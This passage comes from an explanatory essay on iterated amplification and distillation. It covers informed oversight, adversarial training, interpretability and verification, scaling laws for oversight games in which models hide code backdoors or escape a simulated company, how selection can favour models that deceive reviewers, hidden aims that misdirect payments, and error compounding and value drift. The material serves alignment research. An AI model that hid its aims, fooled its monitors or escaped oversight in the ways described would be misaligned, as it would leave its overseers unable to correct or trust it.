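The model prefers a1 to a2:   r(a1) > r(a2)
```

The overseer therefore expects a1 to be better than a2. The model knows nothing relevant that the overseer doesn't, so we have no reason to trust its judgement over the overseer's, and we should also expect a1 to be better. The overseer needs to know which facts the model is using, but doesn't need to fully understand how the model works.

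The argument assumes that the model keeps choosing whatever would earn the most reward, which may not hold in unfamiliar situations. Hubinger also pointed out that a training process might search for a good moment to betray the user and store the result in the finished network as a kind of lookup table. Such a table wouldn't count as a belief, so an overseer that knew all the model's beliefs could still miss the plan. The overseer therefore has to be better informed than the whole training process, not just the final model. In practice, it would inspect A[n+1] repeatedly during training and go back to an earlier version when it saw an attack developing.

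IDA's own precautions can make this check harder. Saunders pointed out in a comment on *Prize for probable problems* that showing each copy only a small piece of the input may make it harder for the group to detect a manipulative message. Christiano's list of possible dealbreakers there includes that informed oversight might be impossible even if amplification works quite well. He thought this most likely when the overseer has to decide which behaviour counts as catastrophic.

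### Looking for the worst case

In informed oversight, the overseer judges an action that the model has proposed. Before H relies on thousands of copies of A[n+1], the developers also need to know how it would act in situations it has not yet faced. In February 2018, Christiano described three techniques for this, and he expected all of them to work much better with an overseer significantly smarter than the model.

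He asked them only to rule out what he calls malign failures, in which a model competently pursues an unintended goal. Some ordinary blunders can remain. Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* uses Christiano's term "acceptable" for the standard a model must always meet. The standard should be strict enough that people can be happy with a model that always meets it and performs well on average, but easy enough that meeting it doesn't make training much harder. "Never choose an action because it would mislead the user" is a plausible candidate, but "always give the best advice" is far too hard.

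**Adversarial training.** A second system, the adversary, searches for inputs on which A[n+1] behaves unacceptably, and the developers train A[n+1] on whatever it finds. If A[n+1] passes, this shows only that one adversary found nothing in the time it had. Christiano gives an example in which the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A year of searching would uncover about 25 failures, and a thousand years would add only about ten more. The world is much more complicated than any training process, so it will keep producing situations the adversary never tried.

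Some inputs are impossible for the adversary to construct. For example, RSA-2048 is a published number, the product of two very large primes that nobody knows how to find. A model could behave well until it saw those primes, and the adversary would have to factor the number to expose it. Christiano later proposed letting the adversary describe a situation without producing it, such as "the model sees that someone has factored RSA-2048". The descriptions need limits, because no model can behave acceptably in a situation described as "the model has just killed everyone". Shah became more optimistic after reading this version, but thought that success in every known case would not rule out a trigger that nobody had noticed.

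*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tested the basic technique on a filter meant to block story continuations in which someone gets injured. People searched for injuries that the filter missed, some using a software tool, and the researchers trained the filter on those examples. After training, finding a new failure took 26 minutes with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. This was a real improvement, but the filter was still far from perfect, even though anyone can recognise an injury in a story.

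*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes the more realistic claim that training models through debate might be enough where a few mistakes are acceptable, because developers can keep training the system while it is in use. This allows for some misaligned outputs. A stronger guarantee would need better ways of finding the contexts in which a model behaves badly, which is the adversary's job. The weaker claim is enough when an IDA model books restaurants, but not when A[n+1] helps train its successor, because one bad model can affect every later round.

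**Interpretability.** The overseer examines A[n+1]'s internal computations to see what they do. Christiano called this transparency and illustrated it with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematics problems. The humans might solve every problem, and the aliens might conclude that the humans always would. If the aliens could read minds, they might find that the humans cooperated only because they feared death and were waiting for a chance to escape.

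He thought such a discovery was possible because training makes a part of a network intelligent only if that part does something on the training tasks. A competent betrayal would therefore have to use parts of the network that were already active in training, where the overseer can study them on real data. This reasoning doesn't apply to ordinary blunders, which can come from parts that training never exercised. A pass shows that the overseer found no harmful purpose in the parts it understood, so the value of a pass depends on how much of the network the overseer understands. Interpretability tools have improved a great deal since 2018, and researchers can now identify many of the concepts that a large language model represents, but they can't yet show that they have found everything relevant to how it will behave.

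**Verification.** The developers look for a mathematical proof that no input makes A[n+1] behave unacceptably. A proof would be stronger than any number of tests because it covers inputs that nobody has thought of, but it establishes only the property that the developers wrote down. Nobody knows how to write down everything people want. Christiano considered this, at first sight, the more serious obstacle. He suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer, H, as the specification. If developers trust a model of H, they can combine copies of it into a trusted model of the first amplified group, verify A[1] against that, and repeat the process each round.

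One commenter objected that the proof methods of the time assumed fast, unlimited access to the specification, whereas consulting the overseer is slow and takes a lot of resources. The commenter expected a proof to need vastly more queries than training does. Christiano replied that this might not hold when the property is easy to satisfy and the task itself uses almost all of the model's ability. His examples of existing work included proofs that small changes to an image can't alter a classifier's answer. Such proofs cover networks far smaller than the language models of 2026, and "small change to an image" is much easier to define than "misleading the user".

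Developers can combine all three techniques. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025), the field has increasingly accepted that no single technique guarantees safety and has turned to several layers of protection instead. Dung and Mai ask whether those layers fail under the same conditions. If three independent checks each miss a tenth of dangerous models, only one dangerous model in a thousand gets past them all, but if all three miss the same tenth, the second and third checks add nothing. In IDA, one amplified group would run every check, so its blind spots would affect all three.

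### The case for small steps

Checks of this kind seem hopeless if the model is far more intelligent than whoever performs them. In a 2017 discussion with Yudkowsky and Buck Shlegeris, who later co-wrote the 2018 paper on IDA, Christiano agreed that people would not survive interacting with a large enough black box. He was still optimistic because developers never have to jump straight to a far more intelligent model. They can produce an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 before anyone tries to produce one with an IQ of 200. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes a network a little at a time, so ability should rise almost continuously. Alignment could then be an "inductive invariant", a property that each small step preserves, and developers would never have to add it to a system that is already very powerful.

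Shlegeris guessed Yudkowsky would answer that an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would be very useful for building the next one, but that developers are unlikely to get it. On this view, even a stupid aligned AI requires a powerful learning process, which may already create hidden optimisers with aims of their own. The danger would then be present in A[0], before any overseer had an advantage. Shlegeris added that training a long sequence of models to imitate one another would probably be uncompetitive, so somebody else would build the AI with an IQ of 200 directly.

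Christiano replied that the first round needs only a subhuman AI like those that existed at the time, so anyone who thinks it will fail should be able to name something that existing systems can't do. Shlegeris, still speaking for Yudkowsky, suggested that existing neural networks couldn't help much with amplification. To do so, they would need features such as attention, memory and planning, and the hidden optimisers would come with those features.

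Language models can now split questions and answer the parts, so A[0] can be capable enough to help. But the first round looked safe because A[0] was expected to be too simple to have hidden aims, and developers can no longer rely on that. They have to check A[0] as carefully as any later model, without an earlier group to do the checking.

A small difference in ability can also make a large difference in behaviour. If A[4] cannot tell a test from real work and A[5] can, they may score almost the same on most tasks, but only A[5] can behave well just for the test. Small steps help an overseer most when the signs of trouble also grow gradually.

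### Measuring oversight across a gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes with the difference in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees. They had language models compete in four games, in which one side, the Guard, plays the overseer and the other, the Houdini, tries to escape oversight.

The researchers measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points above another should win about ten times out of eleven. Each model got one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini in each game. The researchers measured general ability by the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected that, as general ability increased, skill at a game would stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise roughly in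 a straight line, and level off once the model played perfectly. The results from a simple counting game largely fitted this pattern.

| Game | What the Guard must do | Effect of greater general ability | Guard's success when the Houdini is 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the one secret Mafia member | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side after two models argue | Guards improve, Houdinis stay level | 51.7% |
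| Backdoor Code | Find a fault deliberately hidden in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping its company in a simulated story | Guards improve, Houdinis stay roughly level | 9.4% |

The figures in the last column are estimates from the fitted ratings, using the best number of intermediate steps for each game. Success generally falls further as the gap widens. The Debate result is also poor, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

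Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to inspecting a new model. Its slopes suggest that greater ability helps with hiding faults more than with finding them. However, the stronger Houdinis did better mainly because their programs worked. Among backdoors that passed the original tests and triggered correctly, those from smarter models got past the Guard no more often. The backdoors were also simpler than real ones, and a person could often spot them.

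To study several smaller steps, Engels and colleagues imagined a trusted Guard overseeing a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the Guard for the next. Every step has to succeed. If one extra point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides, their formula reduces to this:

```
Chance of success at one step  =  1 / (1 + 10^((D/n - a) / 400))
Chance that all n steps succeed  =  (chance at one step)^n

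D = total gap in general ability
n = number of steps
a = the Guard's advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability
```

More steps make D/n smaller and each step easier, but they also add more chances to fail. For a total gap of 600 points, the formula gives:

| Guard's advantage at equal ability | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +500 points | 36% | 58% | 61% | 56% |
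| 0 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| −100 points | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.02% |

Small steps therefore help only if the game already favours the overseer. Without that advantage, the Guard is more likely to lose than win at each step, however small, and a single large step is the least bad choice. The researchers' analysis puts the best step size at about 174 points even when the Guard's advantage is enormous. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best over a middle range of gaps, and one step was best for larger gaps.

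This supports Christiano's argument only if amplification makes a group better at finding hidden faults, not just better at the tasks that A[n+1] performs. His overseer is an amplified group, and those experiments used no such groups. In the formula, amplification would appear as a larger value of *a*. The 2018 experiments don't show whether amplification has this effect, because their groups did not look for hidden faults.

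The percentages are not forecasts for real systems either. Engels and colleagues told models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, and they calculated the multi-step results without running a sequence of models. They also treated the steps as independent. In IDA, a model that gets through one check undetected helps perform the next one, which could make that check much less likely to succeed.

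### What repeated testing selects for

Armstrong objects that the checks themselves may shape the models in a harmful way. In his example, H gives the same question to several copies of A[n], each with a different starting seed, and stops the others as soon as one produces a plan that H likes. Distillation then trains A[n+1] to find, as fast as possible, plans that H will accept. A few rounds later, A[n+4] might have become extremely good at manipulating H, who would be relying on the same corrupted models to detect the problem. This manipulation can arise without anyone intending it, as can the persuasive messages in Wentworth's tree of copies.

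Rejecting models that seem corrupted doesn't solve this, because H is then selecting for models that seem clean. Armstrong suspects that a corrupt model may seem clean more easily than an honest one. He extends the argument to any imperfect criteria for preserved alignment. This is a case of Goodhart's law, since many rounds of selection will tend to produce a model that maximises the criteria.

A test's mistakes can do more harm when developers use it to choose among many models than when they use it to check one. Suppose one candidate model in a hundred has a hidden aim, and a test catches nine out of ten of these. If the developers train one model and use it only if it passes, the chance that they end up with a bad one falls from 1% to about 0.1%. Now suppose they train a hundred candidates and keep the one that most impresses the reviewer, and that a model with a hidden aim that is good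 at deceiving people impresses the reviewer most. There is a 63% chance that at least one of the hundred has a hidden aim, and if such a model fools the reviewer, the developers will keep it.

A reviewer can set a standard in advance, rather than rank candidates by how good they look, and can keep some tests out of training. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a model is more likely to exploit a helper system that supplies its training signal than one whose output has little to do with what the model is learning to achieve. An interpretability tool that looks for hidden optimisers is an example of the safer kind, as long as nobody trains the model to satisfy it.

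This rule conflicts with adversarial training, which works by training on the failures it finds. Christiano noticed the same problem with interpretability tools. If developers repeatedly remove the failures their tools find, they may be left with only the ones the tools miss. He recommended using the tools in training only if developers have a great deal of faith in them. If they have doubts, he thought they should treat any potential catastrophe the tools expose as a near miss and seriously rework the project before continuing.

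A withheld test also becomes less reliable when developers use it repeatedly. Suppose that a faulty training method always produces a model with a hidden aim, and that the test misses such a model one time in ten. If developers discard each model that fails and train another, they have a 52% chance of passing a bad model within seven attempts. This can happen even if the test never enters the training data, because the developers are using it to choose between models. A record of the number of attempts before the pass would help the next reviewer judge how much to trust the result. Comparing the new model with A[0] could also reveal slow changes that a comparison with the previous model would miss.

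The reviewers may also have aims of their own. Armstrong imagines being H in an early round and distrusting the people who will direct the later, more powerful models. He might use his copies of A[n] to work out which phrases would persuade those people, or which tasks to delay, and sincerely believe he was right to do so. Distillation would then train A[n+1] on his manipulation. Someone other than H can review the records of how H used the copies, but that person too will eventually need the models' help to understand the records.

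Keeping a test secret from A[n+1] takes more than leaving it out of the training data. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* counts situational awareness, a model's understanding of its own circumstances, among the things that make exploitation more likely even when the helper supplies no training signal. In later rounds of IDA, only Amplify(H, A[n]) will be capable enough to write a demanding test, and A[n+1] is trained to predict what Amplify(H, A[n]) produces, so it may be able to predict the test.

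## How errors grow or are corrected over many rounds

No check catches every bad model, so a developer who runs enough rounds will eventually let one through. Suppose each round has a 1% chance of producing a model without the property the developer wants to preserve, and that such a model never produces a successor that has it. The chance that the property survives is then 82% after 20 rounds and 37% after 100. To have a 99% chance of keeping the property through 100 rounds, the developer would have to cut the risk per round to about 0.01%.

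A model can also fail to keep the property on a small fraction of its calls. Suppose H makes ten calls to A[n] during a task, each call fails 1% of the time, and a single failure spoils the result. If the failures are independent, the group fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If A[n+1] imitates the group exactly, it fails on 9.6% of its own calls. The next group makes ten calls to A[n+1] and fails 63% of the time.

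Christiano warned in October 2016 that repeated amplification could quickly push the failure rate towards 100%, even from a tiny starting value. With ten calls a round, a rate of one in a million reaches 63% after six rounds, assuming that one failure spoils everything. That assumption is pessimistic for ordinary mistakes, because H can often see that a figure in a budget looks wrong. It is more reasonable for manipulation, because one copy that misleads H about the purpose of a payment may be enough to make H approve it.

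### Voting among copies

Engineers have the same problem with unreliable computers, and a standard remedy is to run a calculation three times and take the majority answer. If each run fails independently with probability ε, the majority fails only when at least two runs do:

```
Exactly two of three fail:   3ε²(1 − ε)
All three fail:              ε³
Total:                       3ε² − 2ε³
```

At ε = 1%, the total is about 0.03%. Tripling the cost makes failures more than thirty times rarer.

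Christiano wanted an equivalent for models that choose actions, and called it reliability amplification. He treats an imperfect model as following an aligned policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversarial policy with probability ε. H takes three copies, lets them communicate for a while and has each propose an action. Each copy then approves or rejects each proposal, and H picks at random among those with the most approvals.

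The copies have to judge each other's proposals because most questions have no single right answer. Three good assistants might plan three different trips, whereas three runs of a calculation should agree. If H picked one plan at random, a group with one bad copy would get the bad plan a third of the time. The chance that a group contains a bad copy is about 3ε, so the failure rate would still be about ε. Voting lowers it only if the aligned copies can recognise the bad plan. With ten calls a round, a lone bad plan has to win less than one time in thirty, or the failure rate will still grow each round.

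Christiano describes a case in which voting among copies of a model doesn't help. Each copy picks at random from 100 answers, of which 99 are good and one is bad. Copies that pick different good answers don't agree with each other, so voting can't single out the bad answer, and the failure rate stays at 1%. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, prove a similar result about choosing between a model's own attempts. If the attempts contain no clue about which one is bad, generating more of them doesn't help. Identifying the bad one requires outside evidence, such as the result of a test.

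In one experiment, a language model compared proposed repairs to a piece of software. When it could also read the rest of the project's code, it picked the correct repair over an incorrect one 59% of the time, compared with 54% when it couldn't. In IDA, the copies that vote on a proposal need evidence about whether it would mislead the user, and a copy that sees only a small piece of the task may lack that evidence.

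Long tasks add another difficulty. Suppose three copies are organising a conference, each with its own idea of the event, and H accepts one copy's choice of venue. The other two don't know what that copy had in mind, so they can't take over if that copy later fails. Christiano says the copies must work out a shared plan, detailed enough that the others can continue without any one of them.

### Whether errors settle or grow

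A simple recurrence combines voting with distillation. It is an illustration with convenient numbers, not an estimate for any real system. H makes ten calls per task, three copies vote on each call, and the aligned copies always recognise a bad proposal:

```
With voting:      ε' ≈ δ + 30ε²
Without voting:   ε' ≈ δ + 10ε

ε  = chance that a call to A[n] fails
ε' = chance that a call to A[n+1] fails
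δ  = new error that distillation adds in each round
```

The 30 comes from ten calls that each fail with a probability of about 3ε². The approximation holds only while ε is small.

| Distillation error δ | Starting error | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.40% | 0.15% | 0.11% | Settles near 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 2.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% | Settles near 0.10% |
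| 0.1% | 4% | 4.9% | 7.3% | 16% | Grows |
| 1% | 1% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.7% | Grows |

The error stops changing when ε' = ε, which gives 30ε² − ε + δ = 0. At δ = 0.1%, the solutions are about 0.10% and 3.2%. An error that starts below 3.2% moves towards 0.10%, and one that starts above 3.2% grows. If δ is greater than 1/120, or about 0.8%, the equation has no real solution and the error grows from any starting point.

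In the last row of the table, the error stays below 3% for eight rounds, which might look like convergence during a real run, but it reaches 17% by the twelfth. A developer who stopped measuring after a few good rounds would miss the rise.

Without voting, even a perfect A[0] doesn't help for long. With δ = 0.1%, its first three successors fail on 0.1%, 1.1% and 11% of calls.

Voting also costs ability, because the copies spend time arguing when they could be working on the task. Christiano states the condition for making progress as:

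```
Δ' / log R'   >   Δ / log R

Δ' = ability gained from one amplification
R' = factor by which it multiplies the failure rate
Δ  = ability lost to one round of voting
R  = factor by which voting divides the failure rate
```

Suppose amplification adds 10 points of ability and multiplies the failure rate by ten, while voting lowers ability by 4 points and divides the failure rate by ten. One vote per round keeps the failure rate level and leaves a gain of 6 points. If voting only halves the failure rate, H needs an average of about 3.3 votes per round to keep it level. Those votes lower ability by about 13 points, more than the 10 that amplification adds, so the model gets weaker each round.

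Christiano thought it quite plausible, but far from certain, that some procedure would meet the condition. He wrote that cascading failures could be a fatal problem for building a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones if reliability amplification did not work well.

### Learning from a faulty overseer

A model trained to imitate its overseer also learns the overseer's failures, but training on reward may filter some of them out. If the overseer scores actions from 0 to 1 and is wrong 1% of the time, the errors change an action's average score by at most 0.01, so the model should still avoid anything that usually scores badly. Christiano therefore thought reward-based training had some reliability amplification built in. But a model that learned its task imperfectly would still fail sometimes, and amplification would multiply those failures.

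In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, Richard Möhn planned to test whether IDA needs explicit voting by deliberately making the overseer fail and measuring whether amplification raised or lowered the failure rate. Christiano funded the project. Möhn used the code from Christiano and colleagues' 2018 experiments, which he and William Saunders had adapted and got running.

His first experiments used a very small model, which learned to compute powers of permutations from an overseer that failed at a set rate. The model became more reliable than its overseer. This is likely because permutations follow a strict rule, which a network can learn more easily than random exceptions, so distillation works rather like a vote over thousands of training examples.

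If this happens in general, the recurrence above overstates the effect of random errors, because A[n+1] would inherit only some of them. But one small model on an easy task is little evidence that it happens in general. Möhn called the result encouraging, but said that the experiments gave few insights and that his own mistakes had made some of the other results useless. He left alignment research in 2020, when the reward-based version was still at the planning stage.

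### Errors that every copy makes

The formula for a majority vote assumes that the voters fail independently. Copies of one model share the same weights, so they tend to fail on the same questions. Comparing the copies does not reveal these correlated errors.

Data from Sunkaraneni and colleagues on GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, give an idea of how large the effect can be. The model attempted SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. A single attempt failed on 33% of the tasks. If eight attempts failed independently at that rate, all eight would fail on 0.014% of tasks, or fewer than one in the whole set. All eight actually failed on 21%, or 105 tasks. Sixteen attempts reduced this only to 20.8%. Faults in the tests might explain some of these failures, but the attempts were clearly far from independent.

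In the same experiment, voting worked better when a correct repair existed, because the voters could usually recognise it. Models that criticised and compared the eight attempts chose a correct one on 76.4% of tasks, close to the maximum of 79.0%. Most of the failures were on tasks where all eight attempts were wrong.

Voting makes the result worse on questions that most copies get wrong. If each copy independently fails 60% of the time, a majority of three fails 65% of the time. If all the copies give the same wrong answer, voting changes nothing, so the group's error rate can't fall below the rate of these shared errors.

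The error rate that voting can't reduce can also rise from round to round. Suppose every copy of A[n] gives the same wrong answer to 0.01% of questions. With ten different questions per task, about 0.1% of tasks will include one of these, and the group will get those tasks wrong every time. A[n+1] then learns to give the same wrong answers. The share of wrong answers grows to about 1% in the next round and 10% in the one after, just as it would without voting. Averaging during distillation wouldn't help either, because the overseer makes these mistakes every time, so the new model is trained to repeat them as if they were correct.

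Developers could reduce the overlap in errors by using different kinds of voters. Nuclear engineers use separate safety systems that measure different things, such as temperature and pressure, so that a fault in one is less likely to affect the others. An IDA project might train several models from different starting points, or keep people among the voters. But each of these models would still have learned from H or from a group that H directed, and could share H's mistakes.

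Armstrong described how H could lose control because the copies share a bias, even if they don't conspire. In a late round, H depends on copies to summarise the facts and predict what each policy will do. If every copy has the same slight preference, every summary will be slanted the same way, and H may take their agreement as confirmation.

Testing for this requires an overseer that makes systematic errors, not just random ones, and an independent way to measure their effects. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes a suitable setup, in which a flawed overseer supervises a model on a task that only a stronger reference overseer can evaluate accurately. In a multi-round version, researchers could keep the reference overseer out of training and use it to check whether the flaw spreads.

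### Errors that someone causes on purpose

A model with a hidden aim can fail selectively. Suppose A[n] would misdirect the 1% of payments from which it expects to gain most. Its copies have the same weights, so they are likely to pick the same payments. If they do, all three voters approve the same thefts, and the group fails 1% of the time instead of the 0.03% expected if their failures were independent.

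Christiano's voting scheme also assumes the voters are about equally capable. He gives the example of two people deliberating with a malicious superintelligence, which would probably have far too much influence over the outcome. Even if the people never accepted its proposal, it could tip the vote towards whichever of their own two proposals had a flaw they hadn't noticed.

How likely a model is to exploit the models that help to train it depends partly on what its training rewards. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates several alignment schemes by the main model's ability and incentive to do so. It rates the imitation version of IDA as medium risk overall, because the ability is high but the incentive is low. Schemes such as debate, which use the helper models' judgement as a reward, rate high on both incentive and overall risk. The paper acknowledges that these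 ratings are subjective, but they fit the earlier argument that an imitator gains nothing by fooling its overseer.

Attackers outside the system can also search for an input that makes the model fail. Voting doesn't help if the same input makes every copy fail, so Christiano proposed a separate procedure, security amplification, to make bad inputs harder to find. He measures security by how hard it is to find a bad input, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. If each round doubled that difficulty, bad inputs would be about a thousand times harder to find after ten rounds.

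The weaknesses he has in mind come from H. People respond badly to certain tricks and threats, and a model that imitates H will too. His proposed method, meta-execution, splits each input among copies of the model so that no copy sees all of it. Suppose A[n] fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". One copy sees only the word "playing" and answers questions about it, and other copies see the other words. The copies that put the meaning together work from a description, such as a statement that somebody isn't doing a certain activity. They also vary their wording at random, which makes it hard for an attacker to steer them into writing the phrase themselves.

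This procedure protects against a phrase that nobody knows about, which matters because an attacker may be more intelligent than the group and find weaknesses that the group can't. It is harder to apply to a convincing but wrong argument, since somebody eventually has to evaluate the argument. Christiano suggested that copies could review an outline of how they came to be convinced, then an outline of that review, and so on. A wrong argument that stayed convincing at every level would get through any number of rounds, though he found it hard to think of one. Some judgements may also rest on a single intuition that nobody can split into parts.

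Eric Langlois won $3,000 in *Prize for probable problems* for an objection to the method as a whole. He argued that a group able to answer general questions will probably be Turing complete, meaning that the right input can make it carry out any computation. An attacker could then write a harmful program into the input, and the copies would run it one step at a time without any of them seeing anything suspicious. He pointed out that computer systems often become Turing complete by accident. In one well-known type of attack, the attacker makes a program run fragments of its own code in a new order, without adding any code.

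Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that meta-execution can't work on its own, although he still considered the basic approach plausible. Even if the approach succeeded, it would remove only the weaknesses that come from H, and each distillation could add new ones. The idea has attracted little further work. One reader who searched the LessWrong forum found only one passing mention of security amplification or meta-execution in three years.

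### Drift and the pull back

The errors discussed so far are failures that somebody could in principle recognise. A model's aims can also shift a little in each round, without any single step counting as a failure. Armstrong wrote that IDA takes "a random walk in the space of minds", because only imperfect local criteria guide each step, and he saw no reason to expect the walk to end anywhere good.

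Part of the randomness comes from H, who has to settle conflicts and gaps in human preferences as they come up, using whatever considerations come to mind. Armstrong feared that a value such as friendship might survive only as an empty ritual. Langlois expected some loss of alignment with every gain in ability.

Christiano's claim about corrigibility is that small deviations get smaller again. How much this helps depends on whether the steps share a direction and on how much of the accumulated drift each round removes. Suppose each round moves the model's aims by one unit:

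| | Typical distance from the start after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| Random directions, no correction | 10 |
| Same direction every time, no correction | 100 |
| Random directions, each round removes 10% of the distance | 2.3 |
| Same direction every time, each round removes 10% of the distance | 10 |

This is another illustration, since nobody knows how to measure the distance between two sets of aims. But it shows that even a weak pull keeps drift within a limit, and that a steady push does more damage than random steps. Selection produces a steady push whenever its criteria favour models that merely look good. Correction also has to work everywhere the model might drift. If there is no pull beyond a distance of 5, a model under the steady push in the last row will leave the safe region after seven rounds and keep drifting.

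The correction must also compare each new model with the starting point, not with the previous model. If A[3] gives a client's savings more weight than the client does and helps to judge A[4], the check favours a model with the same bias over one whose priorities match the client's. Voting among copies of A[3] can't prevent this, because they all share the bias.

If A[3] were corrigible in Christiano's full sense, it would ask the client, who provides a reference point outside the chain of models. Narrow corrigibility wouldn't lead A[3] to ask, so someone else would have to notice the bias. If earlier models have gradually changed what the client wants, the reference point has changed too.

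A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* suggested studying drift with AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero. Researchers could let the program influence the calculation of who has won, then see whether training becomes unstable. This would remove the outside reference from training, but researchers could still check who had actually won.

Armstrong was more sympathetic to a version that stops early. Developers might use something like Amplify(H, A[10]) to help work out what people value, then use the answer to build a safe AI. If each round carries a 1% risk of losing the property, it has a 90% chance of lasting ten rounds. He noted that people did not usually present IDA this way.

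### How small each step's error must be

It would be difficult to calculate the total risk if developers had to know exactly how an error in one round affects the next. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove a limit that avoids this problem. Their theorem is about a fixed model that solves a problem in up to L steps, with several candidates for each step and a vote between them:

```
If, at every step the process reaches without an earlier failure,
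the chance of failure is at most F/L, whatever happened before,
then the whole chain succeeds with probability at least 1 − F.
```

In the proof, the chain can fail only if some step is the first to fail, and the chance of that is at most the sum of each step's chance of failing. For a total risk of 1% over 100 steps, each step may fail at most 0.01% of the time. Unlike the calculation by Engels and colleagues, the proof doesn't require the steps to be independent.

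Repeated votes within a step have to be independent. Suppose one candidate is good and one is bad, and each vote favours the good one with probability ½ + σ. After r votes, the chance that the bad candidate wins is at most e^(−2rσ²). If single votes are right 60% of the time, it takes 461 votes to bring this limit down to 0.01%. If they are right 80% of the time, 53 are enough. If the votes share blind spots, even a very large number may not be enough, and the researchers include a separate term for these in their total. Their experiments mostly test one choice between finished answers, so they give little evidence of how well the method works over a long chain.

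The chances of failure in each round of IDA can be added up in the same way, although the theorem doesn't cover training. If each round has at most a 0.01% chance of losing the property, given everything that happened before, then the property has at least a 99% chance of surviving 100 rounds. The 0.01% limit has to hold for A[50] as well as A[1], even with any biases the overseer has picked up by then.

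Developers couldn't establish such a low rate by trial. Even with a perfect test, they would need about 30,000 training runs without a loss to be 95% confident of it. They would therefore have to derive the rate from an understanding of how training shapes a model's aims.

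## Repeated self-training in language models: capability and safety measured

Developers can't yet calculate how much risk each round of training adds, but they can run many rounds and measure what happens. By 2026, a language model could play every part in this training loop. The model gets extra computation or context and produces an answer it would not have given immediately. Training then teaches it to give that answer without that help, and the loop starts again from the new model. In IDA notation, A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(A[n])).

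That formula has no H, so no person splits the tasks, combines the answers or decides what counts as better. These loops leave out the human involvement Christiano relied on to keep the process tied to human values, but they show what happens when amplification and distillation are repeated.

### Solving the same problem again

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, amplify a model by letting it read its own work. In their method, Test-Time Recursive Self-Improvement, the model attempts a mathematics problem, then receives the same problem again with its full previous solution. They label this solution "a previous attempt" without saying whether it was right, and ask the model to solve the problem independently. On each new attempt, the model sees only the one before it.

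The neutral wording matters. The researchers tested four versions on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using problems from two 2026 competitions. The model's first attempts were right 53.8% of the time.

| What the model saw | Accuracy after ten refinements | Wrong answers fixed per refinement | Right answers broken per refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full previous solution, neutral wording | 63.6% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
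| Full previous solution, with an instruction to check and correct it | 60.4% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Previous final answer only | 59.3% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| A solution to a different problem | 50.6% | 14.4% | 13.8% |

An unrelated solution led the model to change its answers most often, but it broke nearly as large a share of right answers as it fixed of wrong ones. What matters is the balance between the two rates. If each refinement fixes a wrong answer with probability f and breaks a right one with probability b, accuracy changes like this:

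```
next accuracy = accuracy × (1 − b) + (1 − accuracy) × f
```

With f = 0.3 and b = 0.1, a model that starts at 50% reaches 60% after one refinement, 66% after two and about 70% after three. The gains shrink because each refinement leaves fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to break. Accuracy settles where fixes and breaks cancel out, at f/(f + b), which is 75% here. More refinements would not take this model past 75%, and a model that started at 90% would fall towards it.

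For the neutral version, Wu and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 65.4%, close to the 63.6% the model reached. The formula is only a rough guide. At the average rates in the table, ten refinements would have brought the model to about 59%, so the early refinements probably helped more than the later ones.

### Putting the refinements into the weights

Refinement at this stage improves only the answer to the current problem. To make the gain last, the researchers trained the model to do in one attempt what had taken it two. The model writes an attempt, a1, and a refinement of it, a2. A frozen copy of the original model acts as the teacher, and always sees a later attempt than the student does:

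| What the student practises | What the student sees | What the teacher sees |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | The problem | The problem and a1 |
| Refining | The problem and a1 | The problem and a2 |

The distillation is on-policy, so the student writes the text it is trained on. An extra loss term lets the teacher that has seen a2 guide the student's first attempt as well. The updated student then writes the next a1 and a2.

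Wu and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised version without the extra term, in which every update copies the teacher exactly. After n updates, the model's attempt k gives the same distribution of solutions as the original model's attempt (n + 1)k. The proof mostly consists of counting. Let T be one refinement by the original model. Each update adds one T to the first attempt and one T to the refinement step:

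```
After n updates:
    first attempt   = original first attempt, then n uses of T
    one refinement  = n + 1 uses of T
    attempt k       = original first attempt, then n + (n + 1)(k − 1) uses of T
                    = original attempt (n + 1)k
```

After four updates, for example, the third attempt matches the original model's fifteenth. The extra term speeds up the first attempt further.

The theorem also implies that training doesn't raise the ceiling, because every attempt by the trained model matches one the original model could have reached by refining for longer. With f = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the trained model approaches 75% sooner but can't pass it. Yudkowsky's imagined Go player had the same problem. In Christiano's terms, the ceiling would be an obstruction to this way of amplifying a model, though another way might get past it.

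Real updates aren't exact, and they could change f and b. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 67.4% on the same two competitions with ten refinements. That is two points above the ceiling estimated for the original model, but the difference is too small to show that training raised the ceiling.

### How much the models improved

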